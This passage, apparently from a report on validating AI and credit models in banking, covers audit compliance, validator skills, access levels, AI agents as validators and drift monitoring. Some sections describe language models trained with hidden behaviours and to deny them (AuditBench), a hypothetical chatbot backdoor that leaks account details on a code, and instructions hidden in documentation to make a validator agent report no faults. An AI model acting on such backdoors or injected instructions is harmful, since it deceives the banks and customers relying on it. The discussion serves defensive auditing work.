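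For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law didn't cover their tool, and an outsider usually can't tell which. Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every public audit they could find as of November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

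These numbers suggest that how many problems are found and reported also depends on whether a review takes place at all. Suppose 100 employers use biased tools and 5 commission an audit. Auditors who find and report every problem will expose 5 tools. If the law instead led 60 employers to commission audits, auditors who found and reported only half the problems would expose 30. The employers who volunteer may also be those with good results, because a company that privately calculates a ratio of 0.70 has a reason to decide that the law does not cover it.

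Those who do comply pick their own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Three firms produced more than half of the published audits, according to AI Audits USA. If DeAngelo is right, such firms have reputations to protect. But nobody routinely repeats a sample of their audits, so there is no way to know how well their concern for reputation protects applicants.

### Two public bodies, the same 32 companies

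In December 2025, New York State's chief auditor, Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.) The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance.

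The city department and the comptroller were both public bodies with no stake in the employers' success, so independence from the employers can't explain the difference between 1 and 17. Effort and method are more likely reasons. The comptroller's staff also had an incentive to find more, since auditors of an agency attract attention by finding what it missed. "Possible" non-compliance is also a lower standard than a proven breach.

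The comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the comptroller's own summary, reposted on the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The city promised improvements. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

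### A study that would settle it

Direct comparisons of internal and outside validators on the same model are hard to find. ECB inspectors found serious faults in models that banks had already validated, and METR raised objections that led Anthropic to revise its reports, but neither case compared internal and outside reviewers with equal time and access.

A good experiment would use planted faults, so that researchers knew what there was to find. Several banks could supply copies of retired credit models. A neutral group would insert ten faults into each copy, such as a leaked input, a wrong definition of default and a segment whose risk the model understates. It would then assign the copies at random among four groups: an internal team with its own manager, developers from another department, an outside firm that the bank chooses and pays, and an outside firm that a central fund assigns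 and pays. All four would get the same data, documents and hours.

The researchers would need to measure what reviewers find separately from what they report. They could save the reviewers' code and working notes automatically, then compare them with the final reports. If an outside firm records the understated segment in its notes but omits it from its report, the firm found the fault and did not report it. The researchers should also count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would score best.

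Reviewers would also have to believe that their findings had real consequences. If they know they are in a test with planted faults, they will probably report everything, so the copies should go through the normal approval process among genuine models. The neutral group would have to make sure that no bank ever used a copy for lending.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the reporting rate from 50% to 60%, with the usual 5% significance test, such a study would need about 385 faults in each of two groups. Detections of faults in the same model are correlated, since a careful reviewer will catch many of them. With 10 faults per model and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 730 faults, or 73 reviews per group. At 12 weeks a review, comparing two kinds of reviewer would take about 40 validator-years. Three-week reviews would cut that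 to about 10, which a group of large banks could manage with a supervisor's help.

A single bank could start with a cheaper test by asking an internal validator and an outside firm to review the same model without conferring. Suppose the validator finds 20 faults, the firm finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The validator has then found 10 of the firm's 15 faults, or two-thirds. If each fault were equally easy to find and the two searched independently, the validator's 20 faults would also be about two-thirds of all the faults in the model. The total would then be about 30, of which the two together found 25. In practice both will tend to find the obvious faults, so the true total is probably higher. The bank would still learn which kinds of fault each reviewer misses, and could compare each reviewer's working notes with their report to see what they left out.

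## What must validators know, and what must they be able to see?

Two reviewers may find different faults in the same model, regardless of who employs them, because one knows more about lending or software or has seen records that the other never received. Even an honest reviewer will miss a fault without the knowledge or access needed to find it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC treated familiarity with the business as part of competence. In 2026, they still called for technical knowledge and modelling expertise but no longer mentioned familiarity with the business. A bank could interpret "appropriate expertise" to include it, or could decide that good statisticians are enough.

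For a machine-learning model, they usually aren't. Validators need at least four kinds of knowledge, and each catches faults that the others tend to miss:

| Knowledge | Faults it catches | Example in a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and machine learning | Wrong predictions for a group, overfitting, tests too small to prove anything | 45 self-employed borrowers default when the model predicted 20 |
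| Software | Live code that differs from the documented model | The code puts borrowers at an exact threshold in the wrong band |
| The business or clinical setting | Data that do not mean what the developers think | "Income" is salary for employees but turnover for shopkeepers |
| Law | Accurate predictions that the bank may not use | The model discounts income from public assistance |

Small software faults can change decisions. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) planted several faults in versions of an artificial credit scorecard. In one version, the live code has a weight of +0.7 where the specification has −0.4. A borrower who has used 90% of their credit limit then scores 561 instead of 536. The pass mark is 550, so the bank accepts a borrower it meant to refuse.

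In another version, the code puts borrowers who have used exactly 80% of their limit one band too low. This understates their chance of default by 4.6 percentage points, but the bank refuses them either way, so a validator who compares only the decisions will see no difference. An experienced software tester would also compare the scores and test values that fall exactly on a threshold.

Validators often need knowledge of the business to explain a fault they have detected with statistics. At the invented bank, the validator knows that the default model understates risk for the self-employed, but not why. Suppose the income column records salary for employees but turnover before expenses for shopkeepers. A shop that takes in $90,000 a year may leave its owner with $30,000, yet the model treats the owner like an employee earning $90,000. A loan officer could quickly explain this. Without that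 help, a statistician might collect data on more loans or add more decision trees, neither of which would correct the income column.

A model may work well and still have legal faults. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants worse because their income comes from public assistance. A statistician may find that an input marking such income improves the predictions, and a loan officer may find that plausible, but someone who knows the law will object. Legal knowledge also helps a validator notice missing evidence. In one of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test cases, the developers count applicants in each district but don't examine how the districts overlap with different groups of people, or how using districts affects who gets a loan.

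Few people have all four kinds of knowledge, so a team's mix of skills matters as well as its size. Suppose a model has 40 statistical faults, 30 software faults, 20 that require knowledge of lending and 10 legal ones. Each specialist finds 80% of the faults in their own field and 10% of the rest. One statistician would find 38 of the 100. If specialists miss faults independently of one another, two statisticians would find about 50, a statistician and a software engineer about 63, and one specialist of each kind about 85. In practice, two statisticians with the same training would probably miss many of the same faults, which strengthens the case for a mixed team. The lawyer may need only an afternoon for each model.

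Validators who lack knowledge may also have to rely solely on the developer for information, which the 2011 guidance warned against. A validator who knows nothing about lending will have to ask the developer what the income column means and will get the same misunderstanding that caused the fault. It is safer to ask a loan officer or read twenty original applications.

Formal credentials aren't yet much help in identifying people with these skills. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are companies' policies and procedures for AI. The requirements cover auditors' competence, but an auditor can be well qualified to check that the invented bank has a procedure for testing segments without being able to carry out the test. A record of finding planted faults might be a better credential for a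 validator, provided candidates had not seen the test cases in advance.

### How scarce the knowledge is

British financial firms understand the AI they build much better than the AI they buy, according to *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded to the survey and 105 completed the full questionnaire.

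About 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their in-house AI, but only 24% reported it for AI from other companies (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For purchased AI, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Asked about difficulties in governing AI, 54% chose applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models.

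These gaps matter more because firms buy so many of their important systems. Third-party AI made up 39% of all the systems firms reported, but 53% of those they considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The regulators cautioned that the responding firms and the survey's scope had both changed, so the increase is only a rough guide.

The firms rated their own knowledge, and people who know little about machine learning may overestimate how well they understand a model. The 77% also describes each firm as a whole. If only the developers have that deep knowledge, the validators still depend on them. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, but the question was different, so the two surveys don't show whether understanding has improved.

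Many supervisors lack skills too. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues report a December 2025 study in which 54% of 148 financial supervisors around the world said they were not sufficiently able to assess or oversee AI tools and models. The Cambridge SupTech Lab ran the survey with Digital Transformation Solutions, a company whose platform catalogues technology for supervisors. The company may benefit if supervisors feel behind, but the supervisors probably have little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

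For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities. About 48% said a lack of AI training constrained their own use of AI, and 47% cited a lack of talent. Using AI and examining a bank's model are different tasks, but they need many of the same people.

Some authorities also lack data on how the industry uses AI. According to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, only 24% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected such data, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Without it, an authority can inspect a model that a bank tells it about, but can't easily choose which banks to visit first. This weakens the case for state examination outside the largest and richest authorities, at least until they hire or train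 more people.

### Levels of access

Validators can use these skills only on what the developer lets them see. Researchers generally distinguish black-box access, which lets a reviewer send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to the whole model. Grey-box access lies in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers information beyond the model itself, such as documents, source code, training data and internal test results.

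| What the validator receives | What it allows | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Tests of accuracy, calibration, segments and robustness | The cause of a fault, and behaviour that only rare inputs trigger |
| Logs, prompts and retrieved documents | Tracing a bad answer to an instruction, the search or the model | Why the model itself went wrong |
| Output probabilities, some internal activations, permission to fine-tune | Stronger attacks, and signs that the model nearly gave another answer | Whatever the developer leaves out |
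| Weights, architecture and all activations | Almost any experiment on the finished model | How the developers chose and cleaned the data |
| Training data and code | Searches for leakage, errors and missing groups | Whether the model actually learned the fault |
| Documents, internal tests and staff | Learning what the developers intended, tried and abandoned | Anything staff do not know or will not say |

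(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Activations are the numbers it calculates internally as it handles a particular input, and fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples.)

Validators can learn a good deal from outputs alone about a credit model, which has a few hundred inputs and a clear outcome, but much less about a language model, which accepts almost any text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling can't efficiently cover so many possible inputs, so results depend heavily on how the evaluator questions the model. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

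Suppose someone has trained the bank's chatbot to reveal account details whenever a message contains a particular six-digit code. A tester who tries 10,000 of the million possible codes has a 1% chance of finding the right one. A tester with the training data could search for a code that appears repeatedly next to account details and might find it in an hour. The training data won't help if the supplier removed those examples before sharing it, which is one reason to ask the engineers as well.

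Validators who can see a model's output probabilities can tell how close it came to giving a different answer. If a chatbot must begin its reply with "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 51%, it may well answer one customer correctly and give the next the opposite answer to the same question. Black-box testers, who see only the replies, can estimate that probability too, but they have to ask the question many times.

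The names for these levels don't reliably indicate what a reviewer saw. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to the records of a system in use, such as its logs, prompts and agents' actions. A company that deploys a supplier's model typically has this access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* uses the term to mean limited access to the inside of the model. A bank with six months of chat logs and a researcher with a model's activations could therefore both accurately describe their work as a grey-box review. A validation report is clearer if it lists what the reviewer received.

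Developers have good reason to withhold their weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which the reviewer can run any process on the model indirectly, without copying its weights. In practice, the reviewer might send code to the developer's computers and receive the results. The reviewer would still need some assurance that the model on those computers is the one customers use.

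Access to staff and documents can reveal facts that are hard to establish by experimenting on the model. For example, METR's written questions about training led Anthropic to recheck and correct its own account. But outsiders rarely get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to model internals, source code, training data and internal test results as very limited, and says that even black-box access depends on the developer's discretion. *Access Denied* (2025) says that most audits cover only the algorithm partly because such audits need less privileged access and the companies under audit find them less invasive.

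According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. A bank's validator could learn about some of this behaviour with little effort by reading customers' complaints about the chatbot.

### Hidden behaviours planted in language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent can audit language models with planted faults. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess when asked directly. They then gave the agent various auditing tools and measured how often it uncovered the behaviour.

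Of the tools the researchers tried, the most effective for this agent used other language models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. Generating prompts and reading the replies requires only black-box access, so deeper access doesn't necessarily lead to better audits. Internal access may still matter, because a more skilled investigator might make better use of it, and a behaviour with a rare trigger could go undetected after any practical number of prompts.

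Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic (invented) documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Better adversarial training, which taught models to resist questioning, made the audits harder still. An auditor's success rate on one set of models may therefore be a poor guide to success on another set, and an even poorer guide to success at finding faults that nobody planted.

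Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and the agent, so other teams can test their own methods on them. A bank or evaluator could use some of the models as a practical exam for job candidates. The exam would be easier than real work, though, because a candidate who has read the public list of 14 behaviours will know roughly what to look for.

### When the bank cannot open the model

Suppose the invented bank buys its default model instead of building it. The supplier's software takes an application and returns a probability of default, but the supplier won't release the code, the training data or the method. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledged that this happens, but they still regard validation, whether by the bank's own staff or outsiders, as an important part of managing purchased models. They describe sound practice as understanding the model's design, development data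 and performance, then monitoring the model and comparing its output with actual outcomes.

A validator can start with questions that the supplier can answer without revealing its method, such as how many missed payments count as a default, which years and regions the loans come from, and how many borrowers were self-employed. The answers come from the supplier, so they are useful mainly for deciding what to test.

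Next, the bank can run its own past loans through the software. It should choose loans made after the supplier's training data end, because the supplier may have trained on credit bureau records that include the bank's customers. It should also send each application as it stood on the day of the decision, so that later information doesn't leak into the test.

This test would expose the default model's most serious fault. Comparing the 45 defaults with the predicted 20 requires only predictions, outcomes and a column showing who is self-employed, not access to the inside of the model. A bank can therefore do at least this much validation of a purchased credit model even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

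Finding the cause takes more work. The validator can copy an application, change "employed" to "self-employed" and score both versions. If the score hardly changes, the model may not be using employment status. If the model predicts too few defaults in every segment, the supplier may be using a stricter definition of default than the bank. Neither result proves the cause, but each gives the bank a precise question to ask the supplier. The validator can also build a simple challenger model on the bank's own loans to see whether the purchased model is worth its price.

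Banks can adjust settings in many purchased models, such as the relative weight of recent and older missed payments. The Federal Reserve and OCC advise banks to document, justify and evaluate these adjustments as part of validation. This work is easy to neglect because the supplier's tests cover the standard version and the bank's staff may consider the product already tested.

A small bank with 50 self-employed borrowers could not tell this fault from bad luck. Ten such banks that use the same software could see the problem clearly by pooling the results for their 500 borrowers. They would need to agree on definitions and protect customers' data, and each bank would still have to check whether its own customers resemble the pooled ones.

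A supplier has the least reason to cooperate after the bank has signed the contract. A bank that wants documents, test results or notice of changes should therefore ask for them before it buys, and be prepared to choose another product if the supplier refuses. This is realistic for credit scores but harder for language models, where a small bank has little bargaining power over a large developer. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms ran their own workflows on outside companies' foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other software builds on.

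In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that simpler banks might rely on suppliers' models without employing their own quantitative developers. Those banks still had to choose models and variables that suited their size and business, which is difficult if none of their staff understand the options.

Banks and their supervisors also disagree about who is responsible for purchased AI. About 38% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of suppliers. Firms and suppliers most often preferred to decide case by case. If each side expects the other to have done the testing, nobody may test for a fault like the one affecting the self-employed.

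British rules leave this responsibility with the firm. British authorities were due to start overseeing four "critical third parties" (cloud companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) in July 2026, but Wraight notes that this oversight is limited to resilience. A supervisor may check whether a cloud service would survive a power failure, but this oversight doesn't cover whether a credit model running on it works well.

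### AI as the validator

A bank short of experts may want AI to do some of their work. Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, built two "crews" of AI agents at the card company Discover. One crew develops models. In the other, separate agents check documentation against the rules, rebuild the model, review its conceptual soundness, analyse outcomes and write the report. Each crew includes a judge agent, and people can intervene. The researchers tried the crews on data about card fraud, card approvals and portfolio credit risk, and considered them effective.

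Rebuilding a model from its documentation takes a person a long time, so an agent that could do it overnight would be valuable. But the same researchers built the developing crew and the reviewing crew on the same software framework. If both crews misunderstand a column in the same way, the reviewing crew will miss the error.

Ahmadi Achachlouei also points out that the Discover researchers did not compare their validation crew with ordinary software that runs a fixed list of tests. A bank that introduces agents will often digitise its records and automate its standard tests at the same time. If its reviews then improve, the agents may get credit for work the ordinary software did.

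Ahmadi Achachlouei's protocol separates the two contributions:

1. The bank sets up a workflow that uses no language model, runs the fixed tests and records every fault they report.
2. It freezes that workflow and adds one task for an AI agent.
3. Two independent validators score the agent's unedited answer. For detection, the agent earns credit only for faults that the workflow missed.
4. The scoring also counts false alarms, unnecessary requests and any false statement by the developers that the agent accepts. A missing or invalid answer counts as missing every fault.
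5. If a fixed test could have caught something the agent found, the bank adds that test before the next round. The agent gets credit once for the discovery.

So far Ahmadi Achachlouei has tested only the scoring, using five scripted policies (simple programs that follow set rules), and has not evaluated a real agent. The policies examined six versions of the scorecard, with five planted faults in total. The ordinary workflow had already reported three of these. One of the other two closely resembles the one in the default model: 45 borrowers defaulted in a segment where the scorecard predicted 20, and the developers called the calibration acceptable.

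| Scripted policy | Faults found, out of 5 | Found beyond the workflow, out of 2 | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats the workflow's report | 3 | 0 | None |
| Asks for more evidence every time | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms from 14 harmless differences |
| Believes the developers | 3 | 0 | Accepts all 3 false statements |

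None of the last four policies found anything that the bank didn't already know, though the usual count credits each with three faults out of five. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a segment test to the ordinary workflow, the policy that only repeats the workflow's report rose from three faults to four, even though the policy hadn't changed. A bank that measured its agent this way might think the agent had improved.

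The test software was itself hard to validate. One early version passed all 41 of its own checks even though it never ran the model it was supposed to compare. People who validate AI validators can make the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else in the chain.

### How many trials are enough

Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a pilot with a real agent on 12 independently written families of cases, with two variants of each. Suppose the agent never accepts a false statement from the developers in any of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 12 independent trials is (1 − p)¹². To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence, we set that chance equal to 5%:

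(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

An agent that fails in 22% of cases would pass all 12 cases about one time in twenty. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. The 24 answers in the pilot don't count as 24 trials, because two variants of the same case test much the same thing. The same arithmetic applies to a human validator who has completed 12 reviews without a failure.

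The agent also has to save enough time to pay for itself. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's example, the system costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per review, and staff time costs $150 an hour. Spread over 20 reviews, the saving needed on each is

($100,000 / 20 + $100) / $150 = 34 hours

The invented bank spends 12 weeks a year on each of its 20 most important models, so it would need to save less than one of those weeks per model. That seems achievable, but the time people spend checking the agent's work and dealing with false alarms must be subtracted from the saving. If the bank did only ten reviews, it would need to save about 67 hours on each.

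Supervisors have begun to report savings of this kind. A central bank told Fernández and colleagues that an internal agent had cut its reviews of risks at supervised firms from a week to less than a day. The agent suggests next steps, and human analysts take over from there. The bank also said it could now catch issues that manual checks might miss, but Fernández and colleagues don't report how many it caught or how many the agent missed.

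Banks should also limit an agent's authority. An agent reads the developers' documentation, and someone could hide an instruction there telling it to report no faults. Ahmadi Achachlouei would therefore let an agent propose findings and tests but never set a finding's severity, close a finding or approve a model. The software should enforce those limits, because a month of good behavior does not prove that an agent will always behave well.

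An AI agent has no promotion to worry about, so it lacks one reason human validators keep quiet. But somebody writes its instructions, chooses its tools and decides how many of its findings to pass on. If the head of lending controls those choices, the agent is no more independent than an employee in the lending department.

### Errors that AI reviewers share

Having several AI models review the same work helps a bank much less if the models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes were, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable. The study covered models available in early 2025, so the size of the effect may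 be different now.

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%

Out of 100 faults, the bank would expect to miss 12 instead of 4. It would also be overconfident in its results, because two reviewers that miss the same fault appear to confirm each other.

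Shared errors are a practical worry because many organisations use the same few suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms and 48% of authorities used OpenAI's models. A bank's chatbot, the agent that validates it and the supervisor's tool for reading the validation report could all run on models from one company. An outside reviewer who used the same model would be less independent than their formal position suggests.

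Choosing a reviewer model from another developer should help somewhat, though models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Fixed tests help more with the faults they cover, because comparing expected and actual defaults doesn't depend on any language model's judgment. For other faults, the bank can have a person review a random sample of cases and record their findings before seeing the AI's report. A person who reads the report first may look only where the AI looked.

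## How long does a validation stay true?

Even a skilled validator with full access examines only one version of a model, for the bank's planned uses, with data from before a certain date. The model, its uses and the data can all change within a week of approval. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to record in their model inventories how long they expected each model to remain valid. That period is partly a guess, so a bank also needs ways to find out if the estimate is wrong.

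People disagree about how to divide effort between approval before use and checks afterwards. State approval tends to emphasise checks before use. For example, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. People who put rigour first often favour later checks, because real outcomes are better evidence than test data. A permanent internal team can do both kinds of check more easily than an outside reviewer.

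How quickly a bank can learn from a model's mistakes depends on how soon outcomes arrive. Customers usually report fraud within weeks, but loan defaults take longer to appear. Suppose the invented bank lends $200 million a year with its default model, and the default rate on new loans rises from 5% to 7% just after launch. If the bank loses half of each loan that defaults, a year of lending costs it an extra $200 million × 0.02 × 0.5 = $2 million. The bank will have made all those loans by the time the first borrowers have had a full year to default. When outcomes are this slow, approval before use deserves more weight.

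### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs, such as when a bank starts advertising on a phone app and its applicants become younger. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, after a sharp rise in rents, a borrower may be more likely to default than last year's borrowers with the same income and debts.

When the mix of applicants changes (data drift), a model can stay accurate if the relation it learned between applicants' characteristics and outcomes also holds for the new applicants. When that relation itself changes (concept drift), the model's predictions are wrong even for applicants identical to those in the training data.

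Data drift can also expose a fault that was there from the start. The default model predicted that 4% of self-employed borrowers would default, but 9% did. Slightly high predictions for everyone else offset this error, so the overall calibration was right, but only for the original mix of borrowers. If the self-employed grow from 5% of borrowers to 15% and nothing else changes, the model will predict about 490 defaults in 10,000 loans and about 542 will occur.

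Organisations cause some drift themselves. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that if a credit model did not keep up with changes in a bank's lending standards, the bank could make costly decisions before the decline in the model's performance became apparent. In medicine, changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement gradually reduce a fixed model's accuracy, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*.

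### How monitoring works

The PRA wants developers to outline, before launch, the tests that staff will use to monitor the model's performance, with thresholds based on the criteria the developers used in testing. Setting thresholds in advance matters because a model owner who sees a disappointing result first can easily find a reason to call it acceptable.

When a bank sets an alarm threshold, it has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose the bank expects 5% of borrowers to default and sets an alarm at 6%. About 833 loans reach their first anniversary each month, so the standard deviation of the monthly default rate is about 0.75 percentage points. Chance alone will trigger the alarm about once a year. If the bank checks 2,500 loans each quarter instead, it should see a false alarm only about once in 23 years, but it may learn of a real problem two months later. These figures assume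 that borrowers default independently, so false alarms will be more common in practice.

Benchmarks can give an earlier warning. The bank might compare its predictions each month with a credit bureau's scores for the same applicants. If the two have agreed for years and start to diverge, someone should find out why.

A bank can learn from overrides by tracking how the loans turn out. Suppose loan officers approve 400 applicants whom the model would have refused. The model predicts that 12% of them, or 48, will default, but only 16 do. The officers evidently have information that the model doesn't use. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated overrides that consistently improve on a model's results, as well as a high rate of overrides, as signs that the model needs revision. It is harder to judge overrides in which officers refuse applicants whom the model would have approved, because the bank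 never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

Outcomes analysis is the most direct check but usually the slowest, so the 2011 guidance suggested "early warning" measures that start soon after launch. If 2% of borrowers normally miss a payment within three months, the bank should expect about 50 among 2,500 new loans. A count of 75 would be more than three standard deviations above that, and the bank would see it nine months before it could measure the one-year default rate. Some of those borrowers may only have set up their payments wrongly, so the guidance still called for full back-testing later.

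The PRA lets owners, users or developers do the monitoring, but wants someone independent to review the reports. A reviewer might notice, for example, that an owner has blamed three breaches in a row on seasonal effects. Validators also consider whether the monitoring is adequate.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index to detect data drift. It compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share at some baseline date, often when the developers built the model:

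PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank divides its original applicants into five equal bands by score, and a year later the shares have moved:

| Score band | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 × ln(1.25) = 0.011 |
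| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln(0.75) = 0.014 |
| 5 (lowest risk) | 20% | 10% | −0.10 × ln(0.50) = 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value means a major shift. The bank should therefore investigate. It should also check the bands to see which way applicants shifted, because the index would be the same 0.135 if they had become safer by the same amounts.

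The rule of thumb does not account for the number of applicants. At a small bank with 60 applicants a month, chance alone would push a five-band index above 0.1 about one month in five. With 10,000 applicants, a value of 0.135 could not plausibly be due to chance.

The index can't detect concept drift. If every band keeps its 20% share while the default rate in each band doubles, the index stays at zero. Because the index uses no outcomes, staff can calculate it on the day people apply, but it can't reveal defaults that take a year to appear. It can also miss some data drift. If the share of self-employed applicants triples but their scores are spread much like everyone else's, the share of applicants in each band will hardly change. Calculating the index for each input as well as the score would catch this change, provided employment status is one of the inputs.

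### How often the rules require a review

Supervisors have moved away from fixed intervals:

| Rules | What they ask for after launch | Minimum interval |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | A periodic review of every model, with full validation at a fixed interval as good practice | A year for the review, none for full validation |
| OCC clarification for community banks, 2025 | Validation as often as the bank's risks and use of models justify | None |
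| US guidance, 2026 | Validation and monitoring at times that depend on the model, its changes and the data | None |
| UK (PRA) | Ongoing monitoring and regular independent revalidation, both by tier | Set by the bank |
| Canada (OSFI) | Reviews after certain events and on a schedule based on risk | Set by the institution |

The 2011 requirement was lighter than many banks thought, because the annual review could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still sufficient. According to the OCC, some people took the "fixed interval" for full validation to be a year too. Even small, simple banks carried out full validations annually, or set up modelling teams in case a supplier's model became unavailable. In October 2025 the OCC said that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models annually. It also promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how widely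 it validated, if the bank's choice was reasonable. The OCC (2026) cited this clarification when it issued the new guidance.

A fixed validation interval suits few models. An annual full validation of a stable model may repeat last year's work with little new data, while a model that changes weekly may be very different within a year. But the earlier standard of "at least annually" forced somebody to look at each model. The Federal Reserve and OCC now let timing depend on a model's purpose, its method, how often it changes and practical constraints. A bank short of validators could use these factors to justify not reviewing a model for five years.

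A lighter review between full ones is a good compromise, and the PRA expects revalidation to be less detailed than the first validation. The invented bank spends 12 weeks a year on each of its 20 most important models. If it did the full review every third year and a three-week review in the other two, the average would fall to six weeks, freeing 120 weeks of validators' time a year. Monitoring would have to be good enough to show when a full review was needed sooner.

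### Changes that should trigger revalidation

OSFI lists events that should prompt a review whatever the schedule, including changes to a model's algorithm, parameters or supporting systems, breaches of performance thresholds, and significant changes to the data. Data changes are easy to overlook because nobody touches the model. If a credit bureau starts to count a payment as missed after 15 days instead of 30, many applicants will suddenly look riskier. A new use also calls for a review, even if the model and its data stay the same.

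Retraining changes a model's parameters, so the new version may behave differently even if the code is identical. A full review after every retraining would often be excessive, and OSFI leaves institutions to decide when a self-learning model has materially changed. The PRA also counts changes that become material over time. It expects developers to compare outputs from before and after a change with actual outcomes.

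A bank that retrains a model should compare each new version with the last one that validators examined. Suppose the bank requires revalidation when retraining changes more than 5% of its lending decisions, but it compares each month's version only with the previous month's. If each retraining changes the decision for 2% of applicants, none triggers revalidation. After a year, the model could disagree with the version that the validators approved on as many as 24% of applicants.

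Suppliers can also change a model without telling their customers. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on news using another company's language model. An upgrade to that model could change the fund's returns without setting off any alert, because no single part of the system would be broken.

A bank can detect many silent updates with little effort. It could send the same 500 stored applications to a purchased credit model every night and compare the scores with the previous night's. If the model normally gives the same answer to the same input, any difference means something has changed. A chatbot's answers vary even without an update, so the bank would have to ask each stored question several times and look for a shift in the overall pattern. These tests show that the model has changed, but not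 whether the new version is worse.

A contract with a model supplier should require notice of changes and guarantee a period in which the old version remains available. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to expect suppliers to monitor their own models and disclose the results to clients. Their 2026 guidance does not mention this expectation.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker of a medical device may need a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, American law has let makers avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. Such a plan has three parts:

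- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed pass marks, release the update and inform users.
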